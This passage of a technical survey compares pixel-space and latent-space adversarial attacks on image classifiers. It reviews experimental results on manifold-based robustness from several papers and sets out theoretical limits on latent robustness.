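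Images of digits don't behave like the spheres either. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of MNIST but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the images. For a real network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance from an image to an error was only 1.3. Digits vary much more in some directions than in others, so the errors can all lie far out in a direction of high variation, away from most images. The limit for spheres therefore doesn't explain why digit classifiers are so fragile.

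Dimension may help reconcile the sphere results with those of Stutz and colleagues, whose manifolds have only six to ten dimensions. The attack found no errors in classifiers for spheres with so few dimensions. If natural images of one class vary in only about 20 directions, as Salvatore and colleagues estimate, the geometry that brings rare errors close to every point on the 500-dimensional spheres would have much less effect on those images.

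### Attacks through generators and eigenvectors

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, argue that the off-manifold hypothesis overlooks a large share of the errors. They ran PGD on pixels and on latent codes, using VAEs for digits and CIFAR-10 and a large GAN for ImageNet. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in percent:

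| Images and training | No attack | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, standard | 98.82 | 3.92 | 10.74 |
| Digits, adversarial on pixels | 98.73 | 95.51 | 15.53 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 91.80 | 5.39 | 3.41 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial on pixels | 80.72 | 50.18 | 8.51 |
| ImageNet, standard | 74.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| ImageNet, adversarial on pixels | 73.31 | 38.88 | 7.23 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks are stronger than pixel attacks, but the table only partly supports this. Against the standard networks, the latent attack was stronger on CIFAR-10 and weaker on digits and ImageNet. The large differences are all for networks trained to resist the pixel attack. The limits on the two attacks also have no common scale. On CIFAR-10, they were 8/255 for pixels and 0.1 for latent codes, and a different latent limit could have changed which attack was stronger.

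It is also doubtful that the CIFAR-10 images were on the manifold. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their VAE was not good enough for these photographs and that even small changes to the latent code produced blurred images. Their comparison does not include accuracy on unattacked reconstructions, so readers cannot tell how many of the errors came from blur alone.

Their second method needs no generator and limits both kinds of attack to the same L2 budget. For each class, they computed the eigenvectors of the training images' covariance matrix, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the images vary along them. In photographs, the top directions are mostly broad patches of light and colour, and the bottom ones are fine pixel noise. One kind of attack changes an image only along the top directions, which approximate the manifold, and the other changes it only along the bottom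 ones.

On CIFAR-10, a standard network's accuracy fell from 92.14% to 12% when the attack used the top 500 directions, to 22% when it used the bottom 500, and to 5.27% when it used all 3,072. The network was therefore fragile in both kinds of direction, and somewhat more so in those along which real images vary.

But the manifold has far fewer than 500 dimensions. If the images of a class form a curved surface with about 20 dimensions, a random change within the top 500 directions would still be almost perpendicular to that surface, and its perpendicular component would be about 98% as long as the whole change. The top-direction attack finds smoother perturbations than ordinary PGD does, but most of them are probably off the manifold too.

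The results for an adversarially trained network are hard to interpret. Xiao and colleagues report 58.74% accuracy against attacks restricted to the bottom 1,000 directions and 66.43% against attacks restricted to the top 1,000, which is the reverse of what they conclude. Both figures are also below the 73.22% they report for PGD in all directions. With equal budgets, the unrestricted attack should lower accuracy at least as much as the restricted ones, because it can make any change they can.

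Their theory is for two classes of data with Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions, where the manifold is the set of directions in which the data vary. There, the ordinary attack goes mainly in the directions with the least variance. Adversarial training responds by treating the data as if they varied more in those directions. If λ is the true variance in one direction, the trained model's estimate is larger by a factor of

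1/2 + 1/(Lλ) + √(1/(Lλ) + 1/4)

where L is larger for smaller attack budgets. With L = 10, the factor is about 1.2 for a variance of 1 and 13.7 for a variance of 0.01. Training on latent attacks instead multiplies all the variances along the manifold by the same factor. Xiao and colleagues saw the same pattern on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where ordinary adversarial training inflated the smallest variances and latent adversarial training the largest.

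This is consistent with Stutz and colleagues' claim that ordinary attacks leave the manifold. The disagreement with the off-manifold hypothesis is over its second claim, that classifiers are reliable on the manifold.

### Curves with nearly unlimited data

The strongest evidence for that second claim is the 94.8% accuracy that Kindermans and Staats measured under their latent attack. They trained the classifier on 66 million images. The same network reached only 89.35% accuracy before any attack when trained on about 33,000 images, and 97.95% when trained on about two million. If on-manifold robustness follows test error, as Stutz and colleagues found, networks trained on less data would have more errors on the manifold.

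Kindermans and Staats then tested whether the pixel attack still worked when the images it produced were no longer off the manifold, by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 to every pixel during training. On images of 60 by 60 pixels, this noise has a typical L2 length of 0.08 × 60 = 4.8, so a perturbation of length 0.15 stays well within the range of images the network has seen. Accuracy under the pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and the remaining errors were mostly on curves that were already hard to classify.

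They take this as evidence that about 92% of the successful pixel attacks worked by leaving the manifold. However, training with noise also makes a classifier's answers change more gradually everywhere, which could explain part of the gain. They note that the same defence was much less effective in earlier experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

They also raised the resolution to 120 by 120 pixels, which adds many directions off the manifold but leaves the set of possible curves unchanged. Accuracy under the latent attack rose to 98.62%, but the classifier became more vulnerable to pixel attacks. One would expect this if the extra pixels mainly gave pixel attacks more ways to leave the manifold.

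The latent attack may have missed many errors, though. Any error within a small latent distance is also within a larger one, so the true worst-case accuracy can't rise as the budget grows. The measured accuracy did rise in this experiment, so the attack with a larger budget missed errors that the smaller one had found. This is probably because the attack pushes the curve towards the other class. An error exists only where the classifier's prediction has changed but the true label hasn't, or the reverse. For an accurate classifier this region is narrow, and an attack with large steps can jump across it. The 94.8% is therefore an upper limit on the worst-case accuracy, and a search designed for such narrow regions might find considerably more errors.

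### The size of the set a network accepts

Salvatore and colleagues studied the images that a network assigns to a class instead of the images that really belong to it. They call this set the network's *perceptual manifold* for the class c and define it as

{x : p(c | x) > 0.9}

where p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to class c. Their samples came from searches that started from random noise. To measure how many directions the samples varied in, they used the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their eigenvectors, the ratio is

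(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Three equal variances give exactly 3. Variances of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.5, because most of the variation is in one direction.

On CIFAR-10, the natural images of a class have a ratio of about 10, while the images that a standard network accepts have a ratio of about 3,060. A different measure, based on distances between neighbouring images, gives about 20 for natural images. For a standard ImageNet network, the ratio is over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528. For CLIP, it is above 135,000, whether the text is "a photo of a bedroom" or a string of random letters. Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch between natural and accepted images "exponential misalignment", because the volume of a set typically grows exponentially with its dimension.

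They argue that this is why adversarial examples exist. If the images a network accepts as cats spread through nearly all of the pixel space, any photograph of a dog will be close to one of them. The more robust networks accept a narrower range of images, and their accepted sets were farther from the random starting images. Even the most robust networks had a ratio of about 250. In one of them, the ratio was between 80 and 140 for the horse, dog and deer classes, and people could recognise some of the samples for those classes.

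Strictly speaking, the set of images above the threshold has all 3,072 dimensions for any such network, robust or not. This is because the network's probabilities change continuously, so if an image is above the threshold, all images close enough to it are too. The participation ratio measures how widely the samples spread, which depends on where the search starts. Random pixel values already have a ratio of 3,072. If a tiny change is enough to turn noise into a "cat", the samples will remain almost pure noise and the ratio will be close to the maximum. The high ratios and the short distances therefore largely measure the same thing.

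The off-manifold hypothesis explains adversarial examples by where the data lie, which no one can change. Salvatore and colleagues instead focus on how much of the pixel space a network assigns to each class, which training can change. They cite the on-manifold errors that Stutz and colleagues found as evidence that the older hypothesis can't be the whole explanation. Their account also predicts that ordinary attacks will usually leave the manifold, since almost all of the 3,072 directions in pixel space lead off it. But they didn't measure how often networks make errors on the manifold, and a network could classify vast amounts of noise as cats while still classifying every natural photograph correctly.

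### Why the results differ

The experiments with latent attacks differ in their manifolds, their budgets and how they determine the true label:

| Data | Manifold | Limit on the change | True label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two spheres | Exact | None; stops at the first error | Fixed by the sphere |
| FONTS | Exact | 0.3 per parameter | Fixed by the letter |
| EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CelebA | Learned, one decoder per class | 0.3 per latent number | Assumed from the decoder |
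| Digits and CIFAR-10 with VAEs | Learned, with the class as an input | 1 for digits, 0.1 for CIFAR-10 | Assumed from the class input |
| Curves | Exact | L2 distance from about 0.02 to 4.8 | Recomputed after the attack |

Classifiers make errors on all three exact manifolds. How often an attack finds these errors depends on the number of dimensions, the amount of training data and the quality of the search. With learned manifolds, some apparent on-manifold errors are decoder failures. The clearest examples are the blurred CIFAR-10 images, which are also part of the evidence that on-manifold attacks are stronger than ordinary ones.

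The budgets are not comparable because each latent space has its own scale, and the same change in a latent number can affect curves and EMNIST images very differently. The curves have codes of 1,200 numbers, so the most damaging L2 budget of 0.075 allows an average change of only about 0.002 per number. This is far below the EMNIST limit of 0.3 but not necessarily stricter. Small budgets alone also can't explain the curve classifier's good results, because Kindermans and Staats tried much larger ones.

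The treatment of labels probably matters most. Kindermans and Staats point out that the earlier experiments put each class on its own manifold and so assumed that no latent change could alter the true label. This is correct by definition for spheres but not for handwriting, where a 1 and a 7 can look identical, so some of the errors those experiments counted may have been correct answers.

Stutz and colleagues saw this problem when they replaced the separate decoders with one decoder for all classes. Even with the limit reduced from 0.3 to 0.1, some characters changed into others. Training on these images with their original labels slightly reduced accuracy on FONTS and EMNIST, whereas training on images from the separate decoders had increased it.

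Stutz and colleagues make the same objection to a 2018 theoretical example that Tsipras and colleagues use to argue that no classifier can be both accurate and robust. In a version with two numbers per input, the first number matches the label (+1 or −1) 90% of the time, and the second is usually near 3 for the +1 class and near −3 for the −1 class. The attacker may shift the second number by 6, so an input from the +1 class whose first number happens to be −1 can have its second number moved from 3 to −3. Under the data distribution, the result is hundreds of millions of times more likely to belong to the −1 class than to the +1 class. A classifier that answers −1 is therefore correct under Stutz and colleagues' definition, and the attack has not produced an adversarial example.

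## Whether robustness of one kind carries over to the other

Norm-bounded attacks mostly find errors off the data manifold, while latent attacks search on or near it, so a classifier could pass one test and fail the other. Earlier results suggest that this happens. In experiments by Stutz and colleagues, more training data made latent attacks less successful but barely affected pixel attacks. Song and colleagues fooled certified digit classifiers with generated digits outside the certified balls. Neither experiment was designed to test whether classifiers that do well on one test tend to do well on the other, or whether training against one kind of attack helps against both.

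### Distances to the nearest error

Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, adapted the usual measures of pixel robustness to latent codes. Their two simplest measures, which involve no attack, are the classifier's accuracy on images decoded from random codes and its accuracy on reconstructions of real images.

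The other measures change the code. Simply adding noise would on average make a code longer than those the decoder was trained on, so Buzhinsky and colleagues use

z′ = (z + εu) / √(1 + ε²), with u standard normal noise

The division brings the variance back to 1, so the noisy codes have the same distribution as the original ones. Their attack shrinks the code by the same factor and then uses PGD to look for the smallest further change Δ that makes the classifier err. They divide the L2 length of Δ by the square root of the number of latent dimensions, so a typical code has size 1. This gives two measures of robustness:

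latent severity = the average size of the smallest Δ that causes an error

latent adversarial accuracy = the share of images for which that size is above a limit ρ

PGD may miss the smallest Δ, so both measures tend to make classifiers look more robust than they are.

Buzhinsky and colleagues used images of digits, faces (labelled male or female) and scenes (bedrooms or churches). For each task, the 2021 journal version covers fifteen small classifiers, three for each of five kinds of training. To make some classifiers robust to pixel attacks, the team trained them on images with visible Gaussian noise, which takes less computation than training on PGD images. The table gives averages for three kinds of training, with ε = 1 and ρ = 0.1. "Pixel severity" is the average L2 distance to the nearest error in pixel space, scaled the same way.

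| Images and training | Accuracy | Pixel severity | Latent severity | Latent adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, one epoch | 94.3% | 0.0023 | 0.065 | 16.9% |
| Faces, several epochs | 97.6% | 0.0028 | 0.088 | 26.3% |
| Faces, with noise | 96.2% | 0.0118 | 0.079 | 18.8% |
| Scenes, one epoch | 93.9% | 0.0017 | 0.056 | 27.2% |
| Scenes, several epochs | 98.4% | 0.0023 | 0.086 | 39.5% |
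| Scenes, with noise | 92.8% | 0.0140 | 0.087 | 29.4% |

Compared with several epochs of ordinary training, training with noise moved the nearest error in pixel space about four times as far away for faces and six times as far for scenes. The nearest error in latent space came about 10% closer for faces and stayed at about the same distance for scenes. Longer training without noise raised accuracy and increased both latent measures. Buzhinsky and colleagues conclude that latent robustness is associated with a classifier's accuracy and not with its pixel robustness.

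The rows for scenes fit this conclusion less well. The noise-trained classifiers were the least accurate, yet they matched the most accurate ones on latent severity. They scored ten points lower than those classifiers on latent adversarial accuracy, so the two latent measures rank them differently. The 2020 version, which tested five classifiers per task, reported no link or a negative one between pixel and latent robustness on faces and scenes. The journal version, which tested fifteen, calls the evidence inconclusive because pixel robustness had a small positive correlation with latent severity and a negative one with latent adversarial accuracy.

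A smaller experiment on ImageNet compared four ordinary classifiers with one trained for pixel robustness. Latent robustness correlated with accuracy (0.47 to 0.68, depending on the measure) and more weakly with pixel robustness (0.16 to 0.57). The robust classifier's pixel severity was about 14 times that of the next best, but its latent severity was only 4% higher than the next best (0.098 against 0.094). Buzhinsky and colleagues take this to mean that its latent robustness was not very different from that of the others. But its accuracy was only 52.2%, and the two ordinary classifiers with similar accuracy had latent severities of 0.062 and 0.073. Among classifiers of similar accuracy, pixel robustness may therefore bring some latent robustness, although five classifiers are too few to be sure.

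No one checked the labels of the attacked images in either experiment. About half of the smallest perturbations found for faces at ε = 0.5 produced visibly flawed images, and the digit attacks needed changes so large that the codes fell outside the range the decoders were trained on. Some of the measured latent robustness is therefore robustness to poorly generated images.

### Breaking Defense-GAN through its own generator

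Defense-GAN (2018) was one of the defences that move each input to the manifold before classifying it. Given an image x, it searches for the code z whose decoded image G(z) is closest to x, and classifies G(z) instead. This should remove adversarial noise, because the GAN can't generate it. Its developers claimed 96% accuracy on adversarially perturbed digits, but Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 55% in the same year.

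Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, a paper they revised until 2019, attacked the step after the projection. Suppose that x and an attacked version x′ are at most ε apart, and that each is within η of its projection. By the triangle inequality, the two projections are at most η + ε + η apart. Any successful attack must therefore correspond to a pair of codes z and z′ that solves

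maximise L(f(G(z)), f(G(z′))) over z and z′, subject to ||G(z) − G(z′)|| ≤ 2η + ε

where L is large when the classifier's two outputs differ. In words, the search looks for two generated images that are nearly identical but that the classifier treats differently. Neither needs to resemble an image in the dataset, which is why Jalal and colleagues call the attack "overpowered".

A fair test of Defense-GAN has to start from a given test image, so for that they searched for a single code instead:

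1. Find the code whose decoded image is closest to the test image x.
2. Change the code to raise the classifier's loss, while keeping the decoded image within the L2 budget that Athalye and colleagues had used.
3. At each step, average the loss over 100 slightly noisy copies of the decoded image. Defense-GAN's own search may end at a slightly different code, and the averaging makes it likely that this code also leads to an error.
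4. Give the decoded image to Defense-GAN.

Jalal and colleagues attacked Defense-GAN by searching latent codes for images within a norm ball around real digits. Its accuracy fell to 3%, or to 5% with the settings its developers had recommended. Because Defense-GAN's classifier receives only generated images, the attack had to find errors on the generator's manifold, and it found one for almost every digit.

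The pair search was less successful against a similar defence for photographs of faces. It found many pairs that the classifier alone labelled differently, but none changed the complete system's output, because the projection didn't return exactly the images the search had produced.

### Training on pairs of codes

Jalal and colleagues then used the pair search for training. The classifier's parameters θ minimise

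μ · [largest L(f(G(z)), f(G(z′))) over nearby pairs] + (1 − μ) · [average loss on the training images]

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares latent training to PGD training, which also places an attack inside a minimisation. In latent training, the attack searches over codes, which have far fewer dimensions than images. It also needs no labels, since the first term of the objective only penalises different outputs on similar images. If every real image is close to some generated one, a classifier that gives similar outputs on all pairs of similar generated images has no adversarial examples near real images, so latent training would produce norm-bounded robustness.

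They used the pairs to supplement ordinary adversarial training. Starting from a digit classifier trained on PGD images, they took one small training step on 50 pairs, ran five more epochs of PGD training, and repeated this about ten times. The table gives accuracy on real test digits under a 100-step PGD attack. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the classifier's outputs for an image and its perturbed version.

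| L2 budget | PGD training | TRADES | PGD training with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 89.87% | 91.82% | 96.25% |
| 2.5 | 75.90% | 68.86% | 95.16% |

These gains are surprisingly large for about ten training steps on pairs. Raising the budget from 1.5 to 2.5 lowered accuracy by only about one point, even though a change of 2.5 is close to the 3.2 needed to erase ten white pixels. The network may have become more robust, or its gradients may have become less useful to PGD. Jalal and colleagues do not report a gradient-free attack that could distinguish between these explanations. They also found that training on too many pairs made the classifier overfit to flaws in the generated images, sometimes to the point of random guessing.

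### Photographs on a known manifold

With an approximate generator, poor results may come from the mismatch between generated and real images. Lin, Lau and colleagues, in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020), avoided this mismatch by changing the dataset. They trained StyleGAN, a GAN known for realistic images, on 69,480 ImageNet photographs from ten broad classes. For each photograph x they then searched for the code w that minimises

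LPIPS(g(w), x) + ||g(w) − x||₁

where g is the generator and LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two images look to people. Finally they replaced x with g(w). They did the same for 7,200 test photographs. Every image in the resulting dataset, On-Manifold ImageNet, has a known code that reproduces it exactly.

They trained the same type of network in four ways: normally, on pixel attacks with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, on latent attacks with a budget of 0.02 per latent number, and on both. The combined method, dual manifold adversarial training, adds the losses from the two attacks:

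minimise over θ the sum over images of [max L(f(g(w) + δ), y) + max L(f(g(w + λ)), y)]

δ is the pixel perturbation and λ is the latent one. The table gives test accuracy in percent. The pixel and latent attacks use 50 steps of PGD. The last column averages accuracy over seven attacks that none of the networks trained on: adversarial fog, snow, elastic distortion, Gabor noise (a striped texture), JPEG compression, and L2 and L1 perturbations.

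| Training | No attack | Pixel attack | Latent attack | Unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.4 |
| Pixel attacks only | 73.31 | 38.88 | 7.23 | 34.3 |
| Latent attacks only | 78.10 | 0.25 | 27.53 | 18.0 |
| Both | 77.96 | 37.86 | 20.53 | 40.9 |

Training on pixel attacks helped a little against latent attacks, but training on latent attacks hardly helped against pixel attacks. Latent training includes no images with pixel noise, so it doesn't train the network to ignore that noise. Training on both kept almost all of the pixel robustness and about three quarters of the latent robustness.

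Among the unseen attacks, latent training alone did slightly better than pixel training against fog (22.39% vs. 19.76%) but much worse against L2 perturbations (5.92% vs. 41.98%). Combining the two methods beat either one alone on all seven attacks, by more than nine percentage points for fog and L2.

Lin and colleagues also tested the networks on the original photographs, which are probably off the generator's manifold. The combined network was still more accurate than the pixel-trained one without an attack (74.72% against 71.08%) and under fog (36.25% against 23.28%), but somewhat less accurate under PGD (34.63% against 37.32%). So the benefits didn't depend on testing with generated images.

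The ImageNet results of Xiao and colleagues match the first two rows of the table to the second decimal, so they are presumably the same measurements and not a replication. NeurIPS accepted the paper by Lin and colleagues in 2020, though the meta-reviewer did not believe the defence worked and considered the dataset an interesting new idea. Lin and colleagues also assumed, without checking, that the latent attacks left the true labels unchanged.

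### Changing the code and the pixels together

A later method puts both perturbations into one image. Lau, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses*, train on solutions of

maximise L(f(G(G⁻¹(x) + λ) + δ), y) over small λ and δ

Their generator G is a normalizing flow, a network built from invertible steps, so G⁻¹(x) is a code that reproduces x exactly. The full method also blends pairs of training images before attacking them, but the blending adds little. The table gives results on CIFAR-10, where the method of Lin and colleagues had to use an inexact GAN:

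| Training | No attack | AutoAttack | Joint attack | Elastic distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 84.15 | 44.71 | 45.71 | 45.16 |
| TRADES | 82.86 | 48.87 | 48.27 | 54.73 |
| Lin and colleagues' method | 82.77 | 34.08 | 36.78 | 56.72 |
| Joint, with a GAN | 76.43 | 43.10 | 43.82 | 39.35 |
| Joint, with a flow | 82.75 | 47.47 | 47.10 | 59.67 |

The method of Lin and colleagues scored about five points below plain PGD training under 20 steps of PGD (45.01% against 49.85%), but more than ten points below it under AutoAttack. Lin and colleagues used only gradient attacks on On-Manifold ImageNet, so the method's good results against pixel attacks there may overstate its robustness. Lau and colleagues blame the inexact GAN, and their own method did lose about four points under AutoAttack when they replaced the flow with a GAN.

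Joint training beat PGD training by nearly three points under AutoAttack, so the latent perturbations seem to have helped with norm-bounded robustness. TRADES, which uses no latent perturbations, did better still and also had the highest accuracy under the joint attack. The joint attack was a weak test, though, because it found fewer errors than AutoAttack against the PGD-trained network. A perfect search would find at least as many, since the joint attack includes every pixel perturbation as a special case (λ = 0).

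The flow also changes what "on-manifold" means, because its latent perturbations are not confined to a low-dimensional surface. An invertible network has as many latent dimensions as the image has pixel values, and every image has a code, even pure static. Reconstruction is exact because the "manifold" is the whole of pixel space. Latent perturbations therefore cover a neighbourhood of x with a different shape than a norm ball, which may still be useful for training.

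On On-Manifold ImageNet, Lau and colleagues could use the known codes instead. Their full method reached 50.85% accuracy under the pixel attack and 23.92% under the latent one, better than Lin and colleagues' method on both. Their results for networks trained only on pixel attacks are more relevant to whether robustness carries over. Compared with PGD training, TRADES raised accuracy by almost nine points under the pixel attack, to 47.76%, but by less than three under the latent attack, to 10.04%.

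### Manifold methods in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers use manifolds in training without always testing latent robustness. Xian, Yang and Yu (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, work with long-tailed data, where a few classes have most of the images. In their main experiments, the largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest. They argue that ordinary adversarial training fails on rare classes partly because the attacks drift into regions with no real data. Their training attack therefore solves

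maximise L(f(x + δ), y) − λ · d(φ(x + δ)), subject to ||δ||∞ ≤ ε

Here φ(x) is the features the network computes just before its final layer, λ is the weight of the penalty, and d is the squared distance from those features to the nearest output of a small generator for class y. The method also spreads the classes evenly in feature space.

On a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, the penalty alone raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 25.9% to 27.6%, and the full method raised it to 34.6%. For the rare classes, accuracy rose from 12.1% to 15.8% with the penalty alone and to 20.0% with the full method. The listed attacks are PGD, its one-step version and AutoAttack, all with L-infinity budgets, so the gains are in norm-bounded robustness. The experiments did not test latent robustness.

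The penalty is also unlikely to measure distance from a manifold. Xian and colleagues train each generator to minimise the average squared distance between its output for a random code and the features of a random image of the class. Since the code and the image are independent, the best generator under this objective ignores the code and always returns the class's average features. If they trained the generators exactly as described, the penalty mainly keeps attacked images close to the class average, which might help rare classes for reasons unrelated to a manifold.

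*Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) found that latent training helped more than pixel training, but the comparison was of accuracy on new data rather than robustness. Training a detector of AI-generated images on attacks that change a diffusion model's starting noise raised its average accuracy from 79.19% to 94.63%, while training on L-infinity attacks gave much smaller gains. Latent attacks suit this task unusually well because anything the diffusion model produces is a generated image, so the label can't change, and even an imperfect image is a realistic test.

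### Choosing a single test

The norm-bounded test is usually the better choice for someone who can run only one of the tests. Held-out accuracy, which almost everyone measures anyway, gives some idea of how classifiers will rank under latent attacks but little idea of how they will rank under pixel attacks. The norm-bounded test also needs no generator and, if the perturbations are small, no people to check the labels.

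A good result against pixel perturbations doesn't justify any claim about robustness to latent changes, as Lin and colleagues' pixel-trained network shows. High accuracy on unperturbed images doesn't justify one either. The face classifiers with 97.6% accuracy withstood latent changes of size 0.1 on only 26.3% of images.

The latent test is the better choice if no attacker can edit the pixels, the main concern is unusual but natural inputs, and a good generator and human checkers are available. Its result is even weaker evidence of the other kind of robustness. Lin and colleagues' latent-trained network had the best accuracy under latent attack but was almost always wrong under a pixel attack of 4/255.

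## How the two kinds of robustness limit each other

In experiments with both kinds of attack, classifiers robust to one were often not robust to the other. But some relations between the two kinds of robustness hold for every classifier. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves several of them for images that a generator G produces from random codes.

### Three distances to a change of answer

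Take a generated image x = G(z) and a classifier f. There are three ways to measure how far x is from a change in the classifier's answer:

- Unconstrained robustness, r_unc, is the length of the smallest pixel change d for which f(x + d) ≠ f(x).
- In-distribution robustness, r_in, is the distance from x to the nearest generated image that gets a different answer, or the smallest ||G(z + u) − x|| for which f(G(z + u)) ≠ f(x).
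- Latent robustness, r_lat, is the L2 length of the smallest code change u for which f(G(z + u)) ≠ f(x).

The first two are distances between images, and r_unc can never exceed r_in. If G(z + u) is the nearest generated image that the classifier labels differently, then the pixel change d = G(z + u) − x turns x into that image. The nearest such image among all images, generated or not, is therefore at least as close to x.

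None of these distances depends on the true label. Even a perfect classifier changes its answer somewhere, for example where a 5 really becomes a 6, so its robustness is also finite. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such "prediction change" definitions from those that require the classifier to misclassify the changed image. Gilmer and colleagues required a misclassification on their spheres, so their limit doesn't apply to a perfect classifier.

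Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, generalises these distances. The framework takes a distribution on the data manifold, a measure of the size of a change, and a set of allowed paths. The "escape energy" of x is the size of the smallest change that reaches the classifier's decision boundary along an allowed path. If the measure is a norm and every path is allowed, the escape energy is r_unc. Restricting the paths to the manifold can't make it smaller, which gives the same kind of inequality as before.

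However, the escape energy along the manifold can be larger than r_in, because a path ends at the first boundary it meets. On a spiral manifold, an image of another class may be very close to x on the next turn, while the first boundary along the manifold is far away. That image counts towards r_in, but a latent attack that moves in small steps from z could easily miss it.

### A classifier on a circle

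Fawzi and colleagues illustrate the distances with

G(z) = (cos 2πz, sin 2πz)

This generator turns a single number, the code, into a point on a circle of radius 1, so each "image" has two pixel values. Adding 1 to the code moves the point once around the circle.

Suppose that the upper half of the circle is class A and the lower half is class B. Let f answer A above the horizontal axis and B below it, but swap the two answers at any point more than 1.01 from the centre. This classifier never makes an error on the circle. At the top of the circle, where z = 0.25 and x = (0, 1), the distances are:

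- r_lat = 0.25, because the class changes at z = 0 and z = 0.5
- r_in = √2 ≈ 1.41, the straight-line distance to either end of the upper half
- r_unc = 0.01, because a tiny step outwards changes the answer

If the swap happened at 1.0001 instead, r_unc would be a hundred times smaller and the other two distances would stay the same. So high in-distribution robustness doesn't guarantee any particular amount of unconstrained robustness.

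A norm certificate can also cover much less than the natural variation within a class. Suppose another classifier is certified to give the same answer within an L2 distance of 0.1 from the top of the circle. On the circle, this covers only the codes from about 0.234 to 0.266, although class A extends from 0 to 0.5. Changing the code from 0.25 to 0.35 moves the point by 0.62, which is outside the certified distance. The classifier could therefore answer B there without violating the certificate, even though the point still belongs to class A.

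Huang points out that accuracy at a single radius is one point on a curve, which shows how the vulnerable share of the data grows with the budget. For the first classifier on the circle, under 1% of the points are vulnerable at a budget of 0.009, and all of them are at 0.011. For more regular cases, Huang proves that raising the budget by a small amount t adds a vulnerable share roughly proportional to

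t^γ, with γ = (m − d)/β

Here m is the dimension of the manifold, and d is the number of directions along it in which the escape energy is locally flat. β is 1 if the energy rises linearly in the other directions and 2 if it rises quadratically. At an ordinary class boundary, d = m − 1 and β = 1, so the vulnerable share grows in proportion to t.

The vulnerable region grows differently when the error lies just off the manifold. Suppose the classifier is right everywhere except in a tiny pocket at (0, 1.1), just above the circle. No point near the top is vulnerable at budgets below 0.1. Above that, m = 1, d = 0 and β = 2, so the vulnerable arc grows like √t, where t is the budget beyond 0.1, and quadrupling t doubles the arc. The formula doesn't apply to the classifier that swaps its answers at 1.01, because its escape energy is flat over almost the whole circle. Huang assumes regular local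 structure and doesn't test whether trained networks have it.

### How far any classifier can keep its answer

The main theorem of Fawzi and colleagues limits latent robustness when codes come from a standard normal distribution. Its proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Let Φ(a) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. If a set of codes has probability Φ(a), then adding every code within a distance η of the set raises its probability to at least Φ(a + η). The increase is smallest when the set contains all codes on one side of a flat boundary and no others.

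The limit follows in five steps:

1. Sort all codes by the answer that f gives to the decoded image.
2. For a class i, let A be the set of codes that get any other answer, and write its probability as Φ(a_i).
3. Add to A every code within η of it. The enlarged set has a probability of at least Φ(a_i + η).
4. The added codes all get answer i, and each is within η of a code with a different answer. Their latent robustness is therefore at most η, and their probability is at least Φ(a_i + η) − Φ(a_i).
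5. Add up these probabilities for all classes.

The result is

P(r_lat ≤ η) ≥ Σ [Φ(a_i + η) − Φ(a_i)], summed over the classes

With two equally common answers, both a_i are 0 and the sum is 2Φ(η) − 1. The share of codes with latent robustness above η is then at most 2(1 − Φ(η)). The table gives this maximum share and the corresponding figures for two other cases:

| η | Two equal classes | Two classes, 90% and 10% | Ten equal classes |
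|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 50% | 76% | 25% |
| 1 | 32% | 62% | 11% |
| 2 | 5% | 24% | 0.5% |

These limits hold in any dimension and for any classifier, including a perfect one, and they don't require G to be smooth. But the typical length of a code grows roughly as √d, where d is the number of dimensions, so a distance of 0.67 is about 7% of a code's length with 100 dimensions and 0.7% with 10,000.

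Large latent radii therefore need an explanation. In a balanced two-class problem, a certificate with a latent radius of 2 can hold for at most 5% of random codes. If someone reports that radius for half of the test images, the certificate may be unsound, or the problem may not meet the theorem's conditions. For example, the test codes may not follow the normal distribution, the classifier may give nearly all inputs the same label, or each class may have its own latent space.

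A classifier reaches the limit if its boundary in latent space is flat. With most other boundaries, codes lie closer to the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues give the example of a checkerboard with cells of width 1 that alternate between two classes. At least 1 − (1 − η)^d of the codes then have latent robustness of at most η. With 100 dimensions and η = 0.01, that is 63% of codes, compared with 0.8% for a flat boundary. The circle is a one-dimensional checkerboard with cells of width 0.5, so none of its codes has latent robustness above 0.25.

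Extending the result to images requires a limit on how much G can stretch distances. If G has Lipschitz constant L, changing a code by a distance η moves the image by at most Lη. The share of images with r_in ≤ Lη is therefore at least as large as the share of codes within η of a change of answer, and the same is true for r_unc. If L is 1 and images are scaled to be about as long as their codes, more than 80% of images are within a distance of 2 from a change of answer. That distance is about 20% of an image's length with 100 latent dimensions and 2% with 10,000. If the generator only approximates the real data, the upper limit on average unconstrained robustness rises by the average distance between real and generated images, paired so that this average is as small as possible.

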